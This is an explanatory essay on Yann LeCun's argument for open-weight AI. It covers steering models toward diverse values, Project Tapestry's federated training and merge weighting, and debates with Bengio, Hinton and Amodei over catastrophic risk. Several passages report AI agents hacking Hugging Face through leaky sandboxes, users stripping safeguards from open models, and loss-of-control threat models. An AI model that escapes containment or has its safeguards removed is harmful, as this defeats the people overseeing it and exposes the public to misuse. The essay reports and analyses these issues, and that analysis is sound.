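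Zhang and colleagues then tried four ways of steering a model toward particular values, using an existing set of preferences people had expressed about answers from 21 models. All four worked poorly because the answers varied too little. The researchers next asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%. All four methods worked much better with answers produced this way.

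This result partly supports LeCun's case. The models could produce traditional answers but rarely did so by default, so a community can bring these out by collecting preferences more carefully. To spread the method, the team released 233,319 comparisons made by people in the five countries. But using many models added less variety than asking one model a better question.

### What instructions can do for closed models

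Anyone can give that instruction to a proprietary assistant too. Schaeffer and his co-authors tested mostly proprietary models and found that using different prompts reliably made the answers more varied. In the Egyptian pilot, telling the model to answer as an Egyptian worked better than continued pretraining in the early runs and about as well in a later one. If a one-sentence instruction can match weeks of training, people who use a closed model that accepts instructions lose little of the variety that open models offer today.

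Instructions also have limits. When Agarwal and colleagues told global models to answer as an average person in India, their answers moved about 20% closer to India on a map of the world's values, but none reached India's part of it. Instructions also can't supply facts that a model never learned, or make it efficient in a language whose words its tokenizer splits into many pieces. And most users never write instructions, so they get the default answer.

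Owners of closed models also control everything except the customer's instructions, including which settings to offer. Some let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, but the customer can't take the result elsewhere. An archive with confidential records can't train such a model on its own machines, and linguists can't add tokens for the Ho language. After the American order of June 2026 blocked foreigners from Anthropic's best models, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads India's state-backed BharatGen project, told Shaastra that India must control the data, the architecture, the training process and the values that fine-tuning adds. Giving a closed model instructions doesn't let a country control its data, architecture or training process.

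### Project Tapestry

LeCun proposes that many countries train a base model together instead of depending on a few existing ones. The AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry on 8 April 2026 with him as chief science adviser. Its organisers trace the idea to an event they held around the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, though LeCun had proposed collaborative training to the UN Security Council in December 2024. He says that with today's open models, "most of the world downloads the result" while almost nobody shapes the process.

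He also presents the project as a way to avoid relying on China. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying at the RAISE conference in Paris that there was "no credible provider of open AI platforms from the West anymore". That is too strong as of December, given Amazon's Ergo, but the best open-weight model is Chinese.

The members include BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York, and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. Common Crawl, which collects web pages for research and AI training, and the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, have joined for the current stage. Shah reports in *BharatGen Joins Global 'Project Tapestry' AI Consortium* that India's wider AI programme aims to cover 22 languages, the same goal LeCun had described for Llama 2.

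Each partner receives the shared base model, trains it on local data, and sends back the changes in its weights. The organisers combine these changes into a new base, send it out, and repeat the process. Partners can also keep their own version and fine-tune it as they like. Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic calls the aim "anti-capture", meaning nobody should lose what they helped build because another member changes its strategy, as Meta did with Llama.

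Keeping the data local does not make it completely private, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. The AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline* lists memorisation among the hard problems, along with how to merge the partners' changes to the model. The merging method also determines how much each culture influences the model. The standard method, federated averaging, weights each partner's change by its share of the data.

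As an illustration, suppose that three partners hold 70%, 25% and 5% of the data and propose changes of +0.10, −0.20 and +0.60 to one weight. The shared change is

0.70 × 0.10 + 0.25 × (−0.20) + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.07 − 0.05 + 0.03 = +0.05.

The smallest partner wanted by far the largest change, but that change has almost no effect on the result. With equal votes, the result would be 0.50/3, or about +0.17. No single weight holds a culture's values, but the same arithmetic applies to billions of weights. With equal votes, however, a country could gain influence by enrolling several institutions instead of one.

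Tapestry's prototype gives each partner's changes equal weight, according to jneums. For real training runs, its engineers favour a more elaborate method, of the kind described in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). The system uses the partners' combined change as a suggested direction for updating the shared model, rather than adopting the average directly. This can make training more efficient, but someone still has to decide how much each partner's change counts. Workshop participants also discussed having maintainers review contributions and undo individual ones, as open-source programmers do. Those maintainers would have considerable power over which cultures end up in the shared model. A small partner can try to restore its own values by fine-tuning afterwards, but the Indian and Egyptian results suggest that this may not work well. The code for the Egyptian pilot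 includes a test of whether cultures stay distinct after repeated averaging, but jneums had tried it only on a toy model.

The first results, released on 1 September 2026, came from four sites in India, Australia and the United States that trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. For the same total amount of training, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had better hardware and network connections than the Australian one, finished first and merged only a couple of the Australian site's updates. Differences in equipment could therefore leave a poorer partner with little say in the shared model, even if all partners have equal votes. Local training did continue when a partner dropped off the network.

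Project Tapestry does not yet have its own base model. The AI Alliance plans to start with an existing open-weight model and move to jointly owned ones later, according to the project's technical site. The first versions will therefore carry the slant of whichever company made that model. The roadmap includes a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026. An attempt to match the best models would start in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the partners can provide enough computing power, data and money.

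## The dispute with Bengio and Hinton over catastrophic risk

LeCun argues for open models by comparing what people would gain from many assistants with what they would lose to a few owners. If a released model could also help someone cause a catastrophe, that harm belongs in the comparison. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit B and raises the probability of a catastrophe with harm C by Δp. Release is worthwhile if B is greater than Δp × C. If the catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as the benefit is good, release is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.

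The case against releasing a model openly depends on Δp, the probability of catastrophe that release adds. Dangers that closed models pose equally, or that anyone could create with information from a public library, therefore don't count. Δp would be negative if closed models carried the greater risk, which they might if a few owners used them to seize power. LeCun in effect believes that Δp is close to zero or negative. Bengio and Hinton think it grows as models become more capable, and they worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

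### Why LeCun expects no catastrophe

LeCun gave his reasons on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He expects developers to build systems about as intelligent as a cat first, then improve them step by step and learn to control each generation, rather than suddenly switch on a superintelligent machine. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take at least a decade. In July 2023, however, Bengio wrote in *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate* that he, Hinton and LeCun all believed human-level AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away.

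LeCun also rejects the idea that an intelligent system will want to take over. Humans, baboons and wolves seek status because they are social species, he says, while orangutans are almost as smart as people and have no wish to dominate anyone. Engineers would have to build such a drive into a machine, and they have every reason to build obedient ones. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence by itself produces ambition, but it doesn't address Bengio's worry that a system with an ordinary objective may pursue it in ways that harm people. In an interview with The Hub, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark described another route to disaster that doesn't require an ambitious machine. Companies, armies and governments that hand decisions to AI may outcompete those that don't, until people have given control away.

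LeCun expects developers to make AI safe the way engineers made jet engines reliable, by refining the design over decades rather than discovering a general principle of safety. He expects them to get some guardrails slightly wrong, see what happens and correct them, and he calls it ridiculous to think that one small error would kill everyone. But aviation also has regulators, who certify an engine before it carries passengers. If a fault appears later, they can ground every aircraft that uses the engine, whereas nobody can withdraw an AI model from use once thousands of people have downloaded it.

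The guardrails he has in mind are part of a design he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would work out which answer or action best satisfies an objective, which could include rules such as obeying humans unless that would hurt other people. He concedes that today's language models don't work like this. He told Fridman that they are "not controllable", and he told The Hub in June 2023 that they are "intrinsically unsafe" and would probably disappear within five years. His assurances therefore apply to machines that nobody had built yet, not to the open language models he wants governments to leave alone. Openness also makes guardrails harder to keep in place, because the fine-tuning that lets a community change a model's values lets anyone else remove its safeguards, just as Perplexity removed DeepSeek's political refusals.

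If someone builds a dangerous system, LeCun expects good people to defeat it with better AI, because they are more numerous and better funded. He imagines Vladimir Putin sending a persuasive AI to talk to every American, and says it would reach only their AI assistants, which would discard its messages as a spam filter does. This defence works only if everyone has a capable assistant that serves their interests. It also gives assistants control over which political messages reach people, so it matters even more who owns them.

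LeCun told Fridman that, according to a growing number of studies, a language model gives no extra help to someone trying to make biological or chemical weapons who already has a search engine and a library. He thinks getting instructions is easier than carrying them out. Even 50 experienced engineers with a precise plan for a rocket engine, he said, would blow up a dozen before one worked. He added that countries avoid biological weapons because they cannot protect their own populations from such weapons. That last argument applies to governments with something to lose, but Tegmark had pointed out to The Hub that some people, such as mass shooters, simply want to kill as many others as possible.

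### The public quarrels of 2023

Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that LeCun called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". A week later, on 22 June 2023, he faced Bengio at the Munk Debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Tegmark spoke on Bengio's side and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on LeCun's.

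Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion that AI poses an existential threat, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Some accounts say that LeCun and Mitchell moved the vote by four points, but the organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, gives three. LeCun and Mitchell won because the result depends on which side changes more minds, though about 64% of the audience still agreed with the motion.

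The argument moved to Facebook in October, when LeCun called on a "silent majority" of AI scientists who trusted the technology to speak up. VentureBeat reports that Bengio replied that nobody yet understood how to design safe, powerful AI, and that he likened openly releasing powerful systems to giving away dangerous weapons. LeCun answered that researchers should design AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, and that its purpose is to enhance human intelligence. Jason Eisner, a Microsoft researcher and Johns Hopkins professor, defended the weapons comparison. Bengio agreed and said that restricting access could reduce the harm but not eliminate the risk.

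On 29 October, in a post on X addressed to Tegmark, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping an industry's rules to keep competitors out. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to those who wanted to ban open AI research. Bengio had just written in a Canadian newspaper that AI's major risks were keeping him up at night, while LeCun said in his post that he was kept up by his usual fear, that a few companies would control everyone's information.

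In a post quoted by VentureBeat, LeCun said that some of the company heads were genuinely worried but wrong, and that they had "an unwarranted superiority complex". The charge of self-interest is hard to apply to Hinton, who had left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. LeCun's employer, Meta, also stood to gain from lighter rules. A company may profit from a true warning, so we can learn little about the risk from either side's motives.

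Hinton's best-known reply was sarcastic. LeCun had asked whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*, Hinton answered, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer", and added that the good guys would always have bigger ones. LeCun thought the comparison was irrelevant, writing that AI "is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities".

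LeCun was right that language models differ from nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb has almost no peaceful use, so people lose little by being denied one, while restricting a language model also takes away a tutor, a translator and a programmer. But Hinton was mocking the inference that wide access is safe because the good side will be stronger. Whether that is true depends on how well defence works, whatever the designers intended. A bigger nuclear arsenal doesn't stop a bomb, and it deters only attackers whom the victim can identify and punish.

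LeCun had accepted in June that a useful technology can be too dangerous to spread. He told The Hub that engineers gave up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets because of radiation and proliferation, and that AI might conceivably be abandoned too, though he was confident it would not be. Hinton's analogy therefore describes AI models in general poorly, but it is reasonable for a few things a model might be able to do, such as helping to make a pathogen.

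### California's SB 1047

The two sides disagreed again in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers of these models to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued a developer whose violations led to serious harm. Bengio and Hinton supported the bill. LeCun opposed it because he thinks lawmakers should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying research and development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

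The bill did not ban open release, since its shutdown rule did not cover copies the developer no longer controlled. But a developer could still have been responsible for versions of its model that others had fine-tuned cheaply. OpenAI can monitor its customers' use and close their accounts. Meta could do neither with Llama, so the same legal duty would have been a heavier burden for it.

### Bengio's remedy for concentrated power

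Bengio shares LeCun's fear that a few powerful owners will control AI. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he recalled discussing the concentration of AI expertise, power and capital before he turned to catastrophic risks. According to Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who's going to control that power?*, he expects that very few organisations and countries will be able to build human-level AI, and thinks this could harm markets, democracy and geopolitical stability. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he also said that open weights help to share power and speed up research, including his own group's work on safety.

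In July 2024, Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which addresses objections he had met in many debates, including those with "my friend Yann LeCun". He is more concerned about the open release of future models than of past ones. He argues that nobody can recall the weights if a danger is discovered after release. An attacker can prepare in secret and needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everyone, so defenders could still lose even if both sides have equally good AI. He also thinks that a company should not decide alone to release a model when everybody else would bear the consequences.

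In his Senate testimony, Bengio asked governments to limit who can use powerful systems, require independent audits and ban systems that their makers cannot convincingly show to be safe. He also wanted several secure laboratories in different places, under multinational oversight, to develop defences against rogue AI. If these measures worked, they would limit both dangers, because private owners would answer to the public and the weights of dangerous models would not circulate.

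LeCun has no full answer to this. Most of his arguments give reasons to think a catastrophe is unlikely, but no remedy if he is wrong about a particular model. He told The Hub that if people can't make advanced AI safe, "we're just not going to build it". Stopping development would require someone with the power to stop everybody, and releasing models freely gives up that power.

Bengio's remedy also has a weakness, because much depends on who the overseers are. The American government exercised public control over access to powerful AI when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, and people in Dakar or Delhi had no vote on it. Multinational oversight would be fairer to them, but governments would first have to agree to share their authority.

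### LeCun's premises in 2026

LeCun is calm about language models partly because he doesn't think they are very intelligent. In April 2026 he said that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" by manipulating language, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports that in June LeCun made an exception for coding and mathematics, where handling symbols is close to reasoning itself. He said language models are "never going to get there" on anything that needs common sense or planning.

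That exception is large. Coding skill includes the ability to break into computers, and a model can find a flaw in a server without knowing how to load a dishwasher.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, "were leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the cause, but in 2023 he had told The Hub that early versions of advanced AI would be safe because developers would keep them in a sandbox and could turn them off.

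His explanation also supports Bengio's point that a machine can get out of control without any wish to dominate. LeCun told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, many people who download an open model will be no better at containing it. None of this is a catastrophe, but it makes careful step-by-step engineering a less reliable protection than he suggests.

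Computer security offers some support for LeCun's belief that good AI will beat bad AI. In October 2026, researchers who had used OpenAI and Google models to search for flaws reported two critical ones in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's maintainers quickly released fixes. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

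Defence may be much slower in biology. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He wrote that defending a population takes years even in the best case, as the race to make COVID-19 vaccines showed.

The evidence on biological misuse has also changed since LeCun's interview with Fridman. The second *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio and published in February 2026, found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This doesn't prove that a novice could succeed, and LeCun's point about the difficulty of laboratory work still matters, but it is no longer safe to assume that a model helps no more than a search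 engine. The report also warned that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of open models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which undid only a small part of its gain over the previous model's 33%.

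### LeCun's charge against Amodei

In July 2026, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI, two of the three companies that LeCun had accused of regulatory capture in 2023, were now publicly defending open weights. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

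Amodei replied in the Anthropic statement that his company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or terrorists. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

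On 22 November, LeCun responded on X to a video of Amodei at the July 2023 Senate hearing where Bengio also testified. Amodei had warned the senators that a developer loses all control over a model after releasing its weights. LeCun accused him of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and so that Amodei would stay in control, according to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. Amodei had not answered publicly by 25 November.

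LeCun said that Amodei had been doing this since GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, when Amodei was its vice president of research. OpenAI at first held back the full version as too dangerous. The Chinese news site Guancha reported in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) that Cornell researchers later gave the full model's output a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were clearly exaggerated, which is a reason to ask for evidence when a company calls a model dangerous, although GPT-2 had no ability to hack computer systems.

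The rest of the charge is weaker. Amodei's statement contradicts the claim that he wants open models made illegal. LeCun had also told Forlini only weeks earlier that Amodei was "completely deluded", which suggests that Amodei believes what he says. Amodei could be sincere and self-interested, and two of his three measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But LeCun offered no evidence that Amodei exaggerates on purpose.

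LeCun compared Amodei to the Ottoman rulers, who in his account banned printing in Arabic to keep control of religious dogma. He had earlier told Fridman that the ban protected a powerful guild of calligraphers, a version he heard from a minister of the United Arab Emirates. The historian Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), questioned whether the sultans ever imposed such a ban. The European side of the comparison has firmer support, and LeCun acknowledged to Fridman that printing also led to 200 years of religious conflict. Hardly anyone now thinks that the conflict outweighed the benefits of printing. But Bengio and Hinton fear a disaster that, unlike Europe's religious wars, humanity would not recover from.

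Amodei's safety tests could still keep some open models off the market. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, a company that kept the model closed could block such requests and monitor its users, but one that released the weights could do neither reliably. LeCun could fairly object that the rule would favour Anthropic's business. He would still have to explain why anyone should be free to download that model, which his attack on Amodei did not address.
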